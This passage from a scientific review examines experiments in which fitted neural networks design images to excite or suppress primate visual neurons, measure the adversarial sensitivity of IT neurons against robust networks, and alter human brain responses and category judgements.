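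The altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals on visual inspection, but the study did not test whether monkeys or people could tell them apart. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same percept, which would explain how firing could change so much even though the picture seemed not to change. But they recorded about ten sites in an area of roughly 10 million neurons, whose activity probably varies along at least 1,000 independent dimensions. The unrecorded neurons may have responded much as before.

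### Why the models promised too much

The fitted models predicted larger target effects and smaller side effects than the monkeys showed. Gaziv and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each animal's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network can capture. The network may model the visual pathway incorrectly in every animal. Or the network may be adequate, but the researchers may have fitted its connection to the recorded sites inaccurately.

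They tested the third explanation with a simulated monkey whose "neurons" were units from the same network they used as the model. The first two explanations can't apply when the model and the monkey share a network, so only the fitted connection could be wrong. Even when they fitted it with as many images as there are in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the ratio of target effect to side effect was five times lower than predicted.

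The researchers estimate that the ratio for their real sites could not exceed 10 to 1, because the program had to allow some side effects to find any image. A fivefold loss would reduce that ratio to 2 to 1, below the 2.6 to 1 they measured. Fitting errors could therefore explain the whole shortfall, although the simulation doesn't rule out the other two explanations. The simulation also suggests that recording each monkey's responses to more photographs would not close the gap.

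### Reduced firing and silence

All the targets in these experiments were increases. Lowering a neuron's firing poses different problems, the first of which is defining silencing. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second when the animal looks at a grey screen and at 60 when it looks at a photograph. An altered photograph that lowers the rate to 25 removes more than half of the response, but the neuron still fires above its resting rate. Cowley and colleagues altered photographs to lower V4 responses by a third on average, but they measured this decrease relative to the original photograph, so it does not show that any neuron fell below rest. *Letting the neural code speak* uses a stricter standard, defining its "least activating" images as those predicted to push a neuron furthest below its baseline.

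Gaziv and colleagues focused on increases because their preliminary work suggested that decreases would be weaker. Using a model of seven sites, they computed changes to ten photographs that should raise or lower each site's response in turn, while limiting side effects to 0.1 standard deviations. The predicted decreases were typically smaller than the predicted increases. As with the fixed patterns, this comparison is based on the model, not on recordings.

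Some difference of this kind is inevitable because firing rates cannot fall below zero. A site's rate can rise a long way from any starting point, but it can fall far only if the photograph was already driving the site strongly. The site that reached 514 spikes per second, for example, had responded to the original photographs at 54 to 294. Silencing it completely would have lowered its rate by 54 to 294, depending on the photograph, while the actual increase averaged more than 220.

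Drops below the resting rate are even smaller and harder to detect. A neuron that rests at 5 spikes per second fires an average of half a spike in 100 milliseconds. If its spikes follow a Poisson process, it will fire none in 61% of such windows even without suppression. Ten silent presentations in a row would be convincing evidence of suppression, since they would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. For a neuron that rests at 40 spikes per second, a single silent window would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

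### What suppresses a neuron

Karantzas and colleagues found that suppression was possible mainly in neurons with higher resting rates. In macaque V1 and V4, these neurons tended to have less skewed responses, with some photographs raising their firing and others lowering it.

The images that their models predicted would suppress a neuron contained distinct features rather than being blank. In V1, they contained stripes that differed from the preferred ones in orientation, width, phase or texture, and often in several of these. In V4, they contained different contours, textures or colour combinations from the preferred images. A neuron's least activating photographs also resembled one another about as much as its most activating ones did, according to a computer measure of visual similarity.

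The textbook models of V1 predict otherwise. The researchers simulated a simple cell, which responds to stripes in one exact position, and a complex cell, which responds to stripes of the right orientation wherever they fall. The photographs that least activated the simple cell had its preferred stripes in a shifted position, while those that least activated the complex cell had nothing in common.

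Karantzas and colleagues tested the models on photographs that they had shown repeatedly and kept out of the fitting, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. For each neuron, they took the photograph with the lowest predicted response and looked up the recorded response. In neurons with less skewed responses, the recorded response was typically below the resting rate. In neurons with more skewed responses, it could fall almost anywhere in the neuron's range, so the models did no better than guessing.

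That check covers only a small set of ordinary photographs. A reviewer of Karantzas and colleagues' paper objected that nobody had validated the models' responses to the much larger collection searched in the study. The reviewer also pointed out that earlier studies had found suppression tuned to particular images. The paper's new claim is that such suppression is widespread and often unrelated to what excites the neuron.

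### A closed-loop test of suppression

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, ran the missing experiment in V4 of two macaques. They searched 500,000 natural images using the small networks that Cowley and colleagues had fitted to individual V4 neurons. For each neuron, they picked the ten or twelve images with the highest predicted responses and the same number with the lowest. They showed these to the monkey in a later session, together with about 750 randomly chosen natural images. Because the electrodes could shift between sessions, they matched each network to the neuron whose responses to the random images it predicted best.

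For the typical neuron, the images chosen to excite it evoked a stronger response than 98.5% of the random images did, while the images chosen to suppress it evoked a stronger response than only 5.5% did. Both kinds of prediction worked, but the suppressing images did not take neurons outside their natural range, because about 40 of the 750 random images evoked even less firing. Some of those 40 may have ranked that low because of noise, since the researchers usually showed each image only a little more than five times.

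The suppressing images also met the stricter standard, because neurons fired less while the monkey viewed them than during the grey screen that followed. This means the images actively suppressed the neurons rather than simply lacking anything for them to respond to. However, the grey screen lasted only 100 milliseconds and came straight after the image. If a neuron briefly overshoots its resting rate when suppression ends, the comparison will exaggerate how much the image suppressed it.

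All of those images were natural ones that a network had selected. Gondur and colleagues also synthesized images to suppress the neurons, using the same gradient methods that produce exciting images. The networks often predicted the lowest responses for the synthesized images, but in the monkeys, the selected natural images suppressed the neurons more strongly. The two kinds of image excited the neurons about equally well, as in Cowley and colleagues' earlier test.

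In these V4 experiments, the best photographs suppressed neurons more than computed images did, even though computed images have made neurons fire more than the best photographs tested. One possible reason is that a network whose output has no lower limit can keep predicting decreases after the real neuron has stopped firing, so the program goes on making changes that have no real effect. Another possible reason is that the networks are less accurate for images unlike those used to fit them.

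### Suppression and the rest of the group

A neuron that falls silent can still affect the rest of the brain. Gondur and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects using only the predicted responses of model V4 neurons. When they removed the lower part of every neuron's range, leaving only strong responses, they needed about 2.5 times as many neurons to reach the same accuracy. In these models, at least, a low firing rate carries information about the object. An image that suppresses the wrong neurons could therefore, in principle, be as misleading as one that excites them.

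An image that suppresses one neuron also tends to affect others. Karantzas and colleagues took the photographs that most and least activated each neuron and predicted how the other neurons in the same area would respond. The least activating photographs were unusually likely to push other neurons towards the top or bottom of their response range. The same was true when they predicted one monkey's responses to images chosen for the other monkey's neurons, and they found a similar pattern in three visual areas of the mouse. Silencing one neuron without affecting the others is therefore likely to be at least as hard as exciting only that neuron.

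Suppression might still help with steering. Gondur and colleagues found almost no relationship between the features that excite a model V4 neuron and those that suppress it. Two neurons with similar preferred features usually differed in what suppressed them. An image could therefore combine a feature that excites both neurons with one that suppresses only one of them. This could activate one neuron more than the other even when no exciting feature would do so. Neither group has tested such an image on a pair of real neurons.

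## Small changes to photographs that move neurons a lot

Gaziv and colleagues showed monkeys altered photographs that looked almost the same as the originals, yet some IT sites fired far more to the altered versions. A search for a neuron's best image can change every pixel by any amount. Other experiments allow only small changes to a picture and measure how much the response can change. Researchers have long run this test on image classifiers, so they can compare neurons and networks on the same measure. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran it on neurons in monkey IT in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*.

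### Perturbation size in grey levels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and here each number lies between 0 and 1. If δ is the list of changes to those numbers, the perturbation size is its Euclidean length:

‖δ‖ = √( δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀₅₂₈² )

When the change is spread evenly over the picture, each number changes by the size divided by √150,528, which is about 388. Computer screens usually divide the range from black to full brightness into 255 steps, or grey levels, so the sizes that matter in this work come out as follows:

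| Perturbation size | Average change per colour value (grey levels out of 255) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 20 |

These numbers are small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is about 137 if pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 0.25. Cowley and colleagues changed photographs for V4 neurons by an average of about 10 grey levels, which is more than a change of size 10 would allow on an image of this format.

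The size of a change is only a rough guide to whether people can see it, because the change may be concentrated in a few pixels or spread across the image. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.7, and turning 33 pixels from black to white is a change of size 10. Those 33 pixels are easy to spot on a dark background, but a change of the same size spread over a busy photograph can be hard to find.

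### Peaks and slopes

The toy neuron that compares an image with a template shows why we can learn little about a neuron's response to small changes from its best image. It fires 50 spikes per second for a photograph with a similarity of 0.5 and 100 for the template. If pixel values vary around grey by 0.25, turning this photograph into a perfect match takes a change of at least size 84, or about 55 grey levels per pixel value. The best change of size 10 raises the response only from 50 to 59, and the best change of size 1 raises it to 51.

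A superstimulus doubles this neuron's response, yet small changes to a photograph hardly affect it. Another neuron's response could swing across its whole natural range after a tiny change, even if no image could push it above that range. The response to the best image is the height of the peak, while the effect of a small change depends on how steep the slope is at an ordinary photograph. At the peak the slope is zero, and the worst change of size 10 lowers the toy neuron's response to its template by only half a spike per second.

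The effect of a change depends strongly on its direction. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random change is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the response rises fastest. Random noise of size 10 changes the toy neuron's response to the photograph by less than half a spike per second, while the best change of that size changes it by 9. A neuron's response to ordinary noise, such as the grain in a photograph, is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity to a change computed for it.

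### Adversarial sensitivity

Guo and colleagues call their measure adversarial sensitivity. Let f(x) be a site's average response to an image x. For one image and a size limit ε, the sensitivity is

s = (1/σ) × max |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. If σ is 40 spikes per second, and some change within the limit can move the site's response to one photograph from 100 to 180 spikes per second, its sensitivity for that photograph is 2. The site's overall sensitivity is the average over many photographs.

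Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with network units, whose activations have no natural scale. Without it, multiplying a network unit's output by ten would make the unit look ten times as sensitive. But the division also makes the result depend on which photographs are used. A more varied set usually gives a larger σ, and therefore a lower sensitivity, so a fair comparison needs the same kind of images for the neurons and the network.

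### Six days of attacks on IT

Researchers cannot search directly for the maximum in the formula on a living neuron, so Guo and colleagues used a network fitted to 21 IT sites. They used it to compute small changes to photographs, then recorded the sites' responses to the changed photographs. They refitted the network with the new recordings and computed new changes, repeating this cycle over six days.

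Refitting the network helps because the recordings show which attacks had no effect. It can then correct errors that ordinary photographs would never have revealed, such as a false preference for speckle. The measured effect of the attacks grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

After six days, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, which fits the common view that biological vision is far more stable than artificial vision. Surprisingly, though, the sites were slightly more sensitive than the units of the robust networks.

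The effects were also large in raw firing rates. At size 10, altered photographs from categories that a site did not prefer drove it to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered photographs from its preferred categories. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog, 2022) describes a neuron that responded most to photographs of pressure gauges but, after a small change to the photographs, responded most to those of dogs.

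The figure of 216 is the average response to the preferred photographs, not the response to the best one. The 44% advantage is therefore not directly comparable to the 39% from the first V4 experiments, and it doesn't establish that 310 lies beyond a site's natural range. It does establish that small changes to a photograph can overturn a site's preference for one kind of object over another without replacing the object.

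Smaller changes were enough to make neurons respond equally to the two kinds of photograph. The required size is about 2.5 in the paper's text but 4.0 ± 1.6 in one of its graphs. At either size, the average colour value changes by less than three grey levels.

### Whether people notice

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect changes of size 1. The participants were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Telling those two percentages apart with any confidence would take about 10,000 trials, so for practical purposes people could not see the changes.

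This result may not hold for larger changes. The rise to 310 spikes per second needed changes ten times as large, which people might notice. It is less clear whether they would notice changes of size 2.5 to 4.0. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, mention pilot data in which noise of size 5 was below the threshold for detection. If that holds for changes designed for IT sites, an invisible change could make a photograph of the wrong kind of object as effective as one of the right kind. I would want to see this tested on the same images, though, because changes computed with robust networks tend to form coherent shapes, which may be easier to see than noise.

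The detection test also involved people, while the recordings came from monkeys, and Guo and colleagues did not test what the monkeys saw. Failing to detect a change in a picture is different from mistaking the picture for something else.

### Why the neural figure is a lower bound

The formula uses the largest effect that any change within the size limit can have. A program can get close to that maximum for a network unit by following the unit's exact gradient, but for a neural site it has only the gradient of a fitted network. Some other change of the same size would probably affect the site's response more, so the site's true sensitivity is at least as high as the measured one.

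The 2.7-fold gain indicates how loose this bound can be. Unless the neurons became more sensitive during the week, the attacks on the second day achieved at most 37% of the possible effect. If the researchers had stopped there, IT sites would have looked clearly more stable than the units of robust networks, and the paper would have reached the opposite conclusion. The attacks on the sixth day may also have fallen well short of the maximum.

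The measured sensitivity depends on the network used to design the changes as well as on the number of days. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard and a robust version of ResNet-50 to sites in the face-selective parts of IT in two macaques. Both versions predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. For five sites in each animal, the researchers then altered each of ten photographs in eleven steps intended to move the site's firing gradually from low to high.

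The correlation between the intended and recorded responses averaged 0.86 in one monkey and 0.71 in the other with the robust network, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 with the standard network. The robust network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one relied more on textures such as hair and fur. An experimenter using only the standard network would have underestimated how easily small image changes can alter the responses at these sites.

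*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* describes a related pattern in a wider range of networks. Networks that fail to control neurons tend to add fine detail to the image that has little effect on the neurons. Some of these networks can still predict which images made with other networks will work. They seem to have captured what the neuron responds to, but their gradients also point towards features it doesn't respond to.

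Noise has the opposite effect. It raises the measured sensitivity, because the formula uses the absolute difference between two responses and random variation can only add to it. Suppose a neuron fires at 40 spikes per second to both versions of a photograph, and an experimenter counts its spikes in 40 windows of 100 milliseconds for each. The two averages will typically differ by about 3.6 spikes per second. With a σ of 20, the neuron would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.18 even though the change did nothing. The measured sensitivity is a proper lower bound only after this noise has been subtracted. It could matter for very small changes, but it is trivial next to the rise to 310 spikes per second.

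### Comparing a neural site with a network unit

The measured sensitivity of IT sites is a lower bound. If their true sensitivity is higher, ordinary networks are less than ten times as sensitive as IT sites, and IT sites exceed robust networks by more than the slight margin measured. The more surprising finding, that IT sites are more sensitive than robust networks, is therefore less likely to be overturned by a better search for attacks.

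Other differences between a site and a unit are harder to dismiss. A unit is a single element, while a site often combines several neurons, and firing rates above 300 spikes per second suggest that these sites did. For example, a site might add up the spikes of five equally sensitive neurons whose responses to photographs have a correlation of 0.3, but which are each most sensitive to a different, unrelated change. The site would be about a third less sensitive than any one of them, because summing the correlated responses to photographs increases σ, while no single change is most effective for all five neurons. This too would make the neurons look more stable than they are.

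The choice of layer is a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues compared the IT sites with units in the network's average-pooling layer, which averages each feature over all positions in the image just before the final classification. An earlier layer, 4.0, matched the IT responses best. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its final classification stable, so the units closest to that classification may be more stable than those in earlier layers. Lonnqvist and colleagues cite work on adversarially trained networks whose inner layers remain vulnerable. A comparison at layer 4.0 might have shown that the IT sites are less sensitive than the units they most resemble.

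Robustness also comes in degrees. Researchers choose the size of the image changes used to train a network, and larger changes generally make its units less sensitive. A finding that IT sites are slightly more sensitive than robust units therefore means that they are close in sensitivity to a particular group of networks, not that all biological neurons are more sensitive than all robust networks.

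The conference listing titles the paper *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, but the published title changes "are already" to "may already be". The more cautious wording suits evidence from 21 sites and a comparison at one layer.

Predictions from a fitted network can't replace the missing measurements. McNeal and Ratan Murty applied almost the same measure to networks fitted to human brain scans, in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Fourteen standard networks predicted the scans with similar accuracy, but changes of size 5 shifted their predictions strongly, and even size 1 had a clear effect. The predictions of robust networks shifted much less. A change computed on one standard network also had little effect on the predictions of the others, which would be strange if the networks all shared the brain's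 own weak spots. The researchers didn't scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, so they showed only that the models are fragile.

### Robust networks since 2022

The comparison dates from 2022, and robust networks have improved since. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust networks, tested on photographs in which an attacker could change every colour value by up to four grey levels, which gives a perturbation size of at most 6.1. Under the strongest attack, a robust ResNet-101 still classified 42.2% of the photographs correctly, and a newer network, Swin-L, classified 62.3% correctly. If these gains extend to individual units, the best robust networks may now be steadier than IT sites by a wider margin. But accuracy under attack measures the whole network, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison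 between neural sites and network units with the newer models.

A network and a brain could be equally sensitive, but to different things. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust networks classified differently. For example, one network classified a picture as a lion with high confidence, while the other classified it as a race car with high confidence. They asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%.

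The four networks had to average 50% agreement with people, however human-like they were, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The range does show that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others. A better test used 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust training evidently leaves networks with different category boundaries from ours, even where it makes them similarly resistant to small changes.

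### Robust perception from sensitive neurons

Guo and colleagues found that IT neurons are far more sensitive to small changes than expected. They present this as a paradox, because primate vision depends on these neurons yet seems very robust.

Lonnqvist and colleagues reply that there is no paradox unless IT uses a sparse code for object categories, in which a few neurons stand for each category. In such a code, if a neuron switched its preference from pressure gauges to dogs, the animal's perception would change too. If the monkey still saw a dog as a dog, they argue, the natural conclusion is that IT does not code categories in this way.

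They also argue more generally that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a later brain area identifies an object by adding up the responses of 400 IT neurons that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 20. An attack that shifts one neuron by 5 standard deviations moves the sum by only a quarter of its own standard deviation, which hardly matters. An attack that shifts all 400 neurons by 0.2 in the same direction moves the sum by 4 of its standard deviations, so the system would fail even though each neuron would look stable in a recording.

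The objection's logic is right, so the sensitivity of 21 sites cannot tell us how easily a monkey can be fooled. But the objection depends on the premise that the monkey was not fooled, which neither side tested and which Lonnqvist and colleagues openly say they assume. The experiment does rule out the simplest explanation of robust vision, that IT neurons barely react to small changes. If perception is stable under such changes, it must be stable despite the reactions of these neurons.

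The paper offers two possible explanations. One is that perception is less robust than it seems. Attackers can compute the worst possible change for a network because they have all its weights. Nobody has had a comparable model of a person, so human vision may never have faced a serious attack. Some later evidence supports this. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that altered pictures that fool leading networks often fool people too, although it used very small images from a collection called CIFAR-10, which give people little detail to judge by. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that changes of up to size 30 can alter the category people report.

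The other possible explanation is that the rest of the visual system compensates for the sensitivity of single neurons. Summing the responses of 400 neurons is one example of how it could. The later recordings by Gaziv and colleagues are compatible with this, since the responses of a few IT sites changed a lot while those of the other recorded sites stayed closer to normal. Both explanations could be true, because perception could withstand an attack on one neuron and still be vulnerable to an attack aimed at the whole population.

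Researchers often rate a neural network model of vision by how closely its activity resembles recordings from a small number of neurons. Lonnqvist and colleagues recommend recording from more neurons and running more tests of behaviour, because a small sample may miss much of what matters if the brain spreads information about objects over a large population.

Guo and colleagues drew a different lesson for engineers who hope to make networks robust by copying the brain. If IT neurons are no steadier than the units of robust networks, copying them may give no protection beyond what adversarial training already provides. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes networks trained to recognize objects while also matching activity from one of seven areas along the human visual pathway. The matching made them harder to attack, and areas further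 along the pathway gave a larger benefit. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, because the gains are measured against ordinary networks, whose units were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites and so had plenty of room to improve. A harder test is whether matching brain activity can make a network more robust than adversarial training does.

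## Effects on human brain responses and on what people see

The monkeys in the IT experiments only had to look at a spot, so nobody knows what the altered pictures looked like to them. People can say what they see, but researchers can rarely put electrodes in their visual cortex, so most human studies either measure brain activity from outside the head or ask people to name what is in a picture.

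### What one voxel averages over

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen rather than spikes. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which changes the magnetic signal over several seconds, and the scanner gives one number for each small block of brain, called a voxel. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used voxels of 3.2 by 3.2 by 2.6 millimetres, or about 27 cubic millimetres. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so each voxel can average over several hundred thousand.

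This average hides the kind of effect sought in the monkey experiments. Suppose a voxel contains 300,000 neurons that each fire 5 spikes per second. An image that drives one of them to 500 spikes per second raises the average by 0.03%, far too little to detect. An image that adds one spike per second to every neuron raises the average by 20%, even if no neuron comes near the top of its natural range. A strong response in the scanner therefore reflects the activity of a large population and can't show that an image is a superstimulus for any single neuron.

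The best image for a voxel, like the best image for a multi-unit site, is a compromise between neurons that prefer different things. In a region that responds to faces, this image is more likely to be a recognizable face than the odd fragments that some single sites preferred.

### Images for voxels and whole regions

Shinkle and Lescroart used scans of six people who had watched two hours of film clips. They took about 78,000 features from 21 layers of Inception V3, a network trained to classify objects, and fitted a set of feature weights for each voxel. Before computing an image for a voxel, they subtracted the average weights of all the voxels, so that the image would show what distinguished that voxel from the others. They then generated the image with 2,500 steps of gradient ascent.

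The images for voxels in V2 had patches of high contrast in the expected part of the visual field. Those for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective voxels contained buildings, streets and ground receding into the distance. The researchers judged by eye how well the images matched what was expected of each region. They did not measure responses to the single-voxel images, so the images are only hypotheses about what the voxels respond to. In one of the more interesting cases, the images for a patch of voxels behind a known scene region looked like upright bodies.

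Shinkle and Lescroart measured responses to images synthesized for five whole brain regions: V3, the object-selective region LO, the fusiform face area (FFA), the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the scene-selective region RSC. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for the other regions; about one would do so by chance. The differences were significant in three regions for one participant but only in the FFA for the other.

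Shinkle and Lescroart then computed images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. V3, the EBA and the FFA each responded significantly more to the images made for that region. The images therefore capture preferences that people share.

However, an ordinary photograph of a face also drives the FFA more than a photograph of a street does. The study included no photographs for comparison, so it shows that the synthetic images contained the right kind of content for a region, but not whether they drove the region more strongly than a well-chosen photograph would.

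### Synthetic images against the best photographs

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) had already made that comparison in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*. They used eight networks, each fitted to one person who had viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. They averaged the networks' predictions to choose the best 40 of 72,000 photographs for each of three brain regions, which respond to faces, bodies and written words. They also made 40 synthetic images per region with a version of BigGAN, and measured the responses of six new people.

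Both kinds of image evoked stronger responses than images chosen or made to evoke an average response. Of the three target regions, the face and body regions showed no significant difference between the synthetic images and the photographs, and the word region responded more to the photographs. The generator had not learned to produce legible text, so it made bottles, watches and speedometers with unreadable marks, while the photographs included road signs with clear text.

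Gu and colleagues found higher responses to synthetic images in two regions they had not targeted, including a face area near the front of the temporal lobe. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they had chosen the photographs for a different face region, the first part of the FFA. The tests did not show that those photographs drove the anterior face area more than average ones did. Photographs chosen for that area might have driven it as strongly as the synthetic images did.

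In a second session, the researchers made new images for each participant, again aimed at the first part of the FFA. That region responded about as strongly to images made for other people as to those made for the participant. Three later face areas responded more to synthetic images made for the participant, but photographs chosen for the participant gave no significant advantage over those chosen for other people.

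Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, replaced the generator with a newer one, a diffusion model. Their program starts from a photograph and changes a compact description of it until a fitted network predicts the desired brain response. The diffusion model then turns the description into a picture, and a second fitted network, not used in the search, predicts the response to that picture.

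Most of the results from NeuroVolve are predictions for images that the researchers did not test in a scanner. These include images for six visual regions, images adapted to individual people, and images meant to raise activity in one region while lowering it in another. For most people and regions, the second network predicted stronger responses to the synthetic images than to the best photographs.

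They did scan people for one target outside visual cortex, the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is involved in emotion. Six new participants saw 65 images of each of five types:

| Images | Measured response of the amygdala |
|---|---|
| Photographs with the highest predictions | Above the neutral photographs |
| Synthetic images made to raise activity | Above the neutral photographs |
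| Photographs with predictions near zero | Neutral baseline |
| Synthetic images made to lower activity | Below the neutral photographs, but not significantly (p = 0.088) |
| Photographs with the lowest predictions | Below the neutral photographs |

The program made the synthetic images by altering the neutral photographs, so the optimization caused the rise. The changes typically added a face with a strong expression, such as an open-mouthed smile. But the synthetic images did no better than the top 65 of 72,000 photographs (p = 0.87). Chen and colleagues suggest that networks fitted to each participant might do better than the average of eight other people's networks.

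Synthesized images had little or no measurable advantage over photographs found by extensive search, as in the large V4 test by Cowley and colleagues. The amygdala result also is not evidence about emotion itself, because the participants' task was to press a button when a picture repeated, and the study did not ask how the pictures made them feel.

All of these scanning studies allowed large changes or built images from scratch. McNeal and Ratan Murty point out that the effect of small, targeted changes on real voxels is unknown.

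### Live feedback from the scalp

Scanners are too slow for a search like XDream, which needs thousands of responses. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, is much faster but mixes signals from large parts of the brain. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used EEG to guide an image generator. They ran most of their tests on EEG simulated by networks. The networks' predictions correlated with real recordings at about 0.33, and noise limited the possible correlation to roughly 0.39.

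In a live test, ten people memorized a target picture and then viewed a series of generated ones. The program used their EEG to choose each new set, and over ten rounds the participants rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the target. Li and colleagues excluded four participants from the analysis relating EEG to ratings because of poor recordings, but give no numerical threshold for exclusion.

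Even if the method works as intended, participants who noticed the pictures becoming more like the target were seeing them correctly, because the pictures were supposed to change that way. In a separate test, the program used people's ratings instead of EEG, and the average rating of how happy the pictures made them feel rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Faces altered toward another category

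In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested both monkey neurons and people with pictures of known categories, altered to make people report a different category. They changed human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human faces, and patches of random noise to look like human faces.

One method used a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons to about 1,000 pictures of objects. The neurons were in a face patch, a part of IT where most neurons respond to faces. The network was not very accurate. The paper gives an average correlation of 0.4, which corresponds to 16% of the variance, but also gives a figure of about 40%. In the main version of the method, the program changed a human face until the 22 model neurons matched the real neurons' average responses to monkey faces.

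The four rival methods were simpler or did not involve neurons. The first blended each face with the most similar of 250 faces from the other category. The second did the same, but first shifted, rotated or stretched the similar face to align the two. The third used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures from one category into another. The fourth was a standard attack on an ensemble of 14 image classifiers.

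Yuan and colleagues tested ten sizes of change to greyscale images. Pixel values changed by about 14 grey levels at the smallest size, which was barely perceptible, and 28 at the largest, which was easy to see.

The two monkeys only had to look at a spot while electrodes recorded from their face patches. To decide whether an altered face had become a monkey face, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the neurons' responses to unaltered faces. It told human faces from monkey faces about 98% of the time. They then measured success by how often the classifier put the neurons' responses to altered pictures in the target category. This measure is closer to perception than the firing rate of one neuron, but the monkeys didn't report what they saw.

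For people, the researchers used an online task with two choices. Each picture stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds (the results section gives 1 second), and half the pictures were unaltered. Four or five people judged each altered picture. The table gives the highest success rates at the largest size:

| Change | Monkey neurons | People | Best control in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (CycleGAN) | 64% (fitted network) | 14% |
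| Monkey face to human face | 69% (aligned blend) | 77% (aligned blend) | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% (aligned blend) | 94% (simple blend) | 18% |

The controls included blurring, adding noise, scrambling, and turning the computed change upside down before adding it back to the original picture. The upside-down CycleGAN changes still succeeded 16% of the time with the monkey neurons, which was not significantly different from the 21% in the first row. The fitted network's 19% is better evidence, since none of the other controls exceeded 4%.

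The neural result for monkey faces is hard to interpret. Blurring and other damage also made the classifier label many monkey faces as human, so the 69% may have little to do with the target. Such damage misled people less, so their 77% is more convincing.

### Why blending did so well

Blending, which needs no model of the brain, worked best on people in two of the three tests. The size of the image changes explains much of this. At the largest size, a simple blend moved a human face about halfway to the nearest monkey face, and a noise patch about two thirds of the way to a human face. A picture that is two thirds face looks like a face, so calling it one is hardly a mistake.

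The fitted network had a clear advantage only in turning human faces into monkey faces, where its images misled people significantly more often than either kind of blend. The network had learned from one monkey's neurons, so this is some evidence that features which drive monkey face neurons also affect people's judgements.

The methods' success rates differed between neurons and people. CycleGAN had the highest success rate with the neurons but was much less effective with people, while the fitted network succeeded with 64% of the pictures in people and 19% in the neurons it was meant to control. Still, pictures that worked on the neurons also tended to work on people. The correlations were modest, at 0.24 or more, but about as high as the differences between individuals allowed. I read this as evidence that the recorded neurons carry some of the information behind people's judgements, and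 that much of the rest is in neurons that weren't recorded.

However large the image changes were, the attack on 14 image classifiers had almost no effect on monkey neurons or people. Yuan and colleagues report that switching a face's category took over 100 times less change for the classifiers than for primates, but they measured the change by its squared size. Measured by the distance between pictures, the change needed for the classifiers was about 19 times smaller with human faces and 11 times smaller with monkey faces.

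### Moving reports among nine categories

Those classifiers were standard. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used robust networks instead and got a very different result. They showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds and then asked them to choose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used a ResNet-50 to design each change to a picture, either to move the picture out of its own category or into a chosen one.

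After a robust network was used to make changes of size 30 to images, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were designed to make an image look like a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes designed with a standard ResNet-50 had little or no effect, even at the same size.

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the study, reports two controls in its supplement. Random changes of size 30 barely affected people, whose error rate was 13.4% on those pictures and 11.6% on the originals. The short viewing time did not explain the effect, since the error rate for changes of size 20 stayed about the same when people had up to 800 milliseconds to look.

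Blending failed completely here, although it had worked well with faces. A change of size 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, so the blend kept most of the original picture. The researchers also blended towards randomly chosen pictures, in which the animal could be anywhere, whereas Yuan's team blended towards the most similar of 250 faces. The robust network produced changes that a mixture of two photographs would not contain.

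The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target category 55% of the time. When it started from random noise, the rate was 70%, though the results for some categories looked unconvincing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo call such short routes between categories "wormholes". They don't claim that every picture has a wormhole to every category, and the gap between 90% and 60% suggests that moving a picture out of its category is easier than moving it into a particular one.

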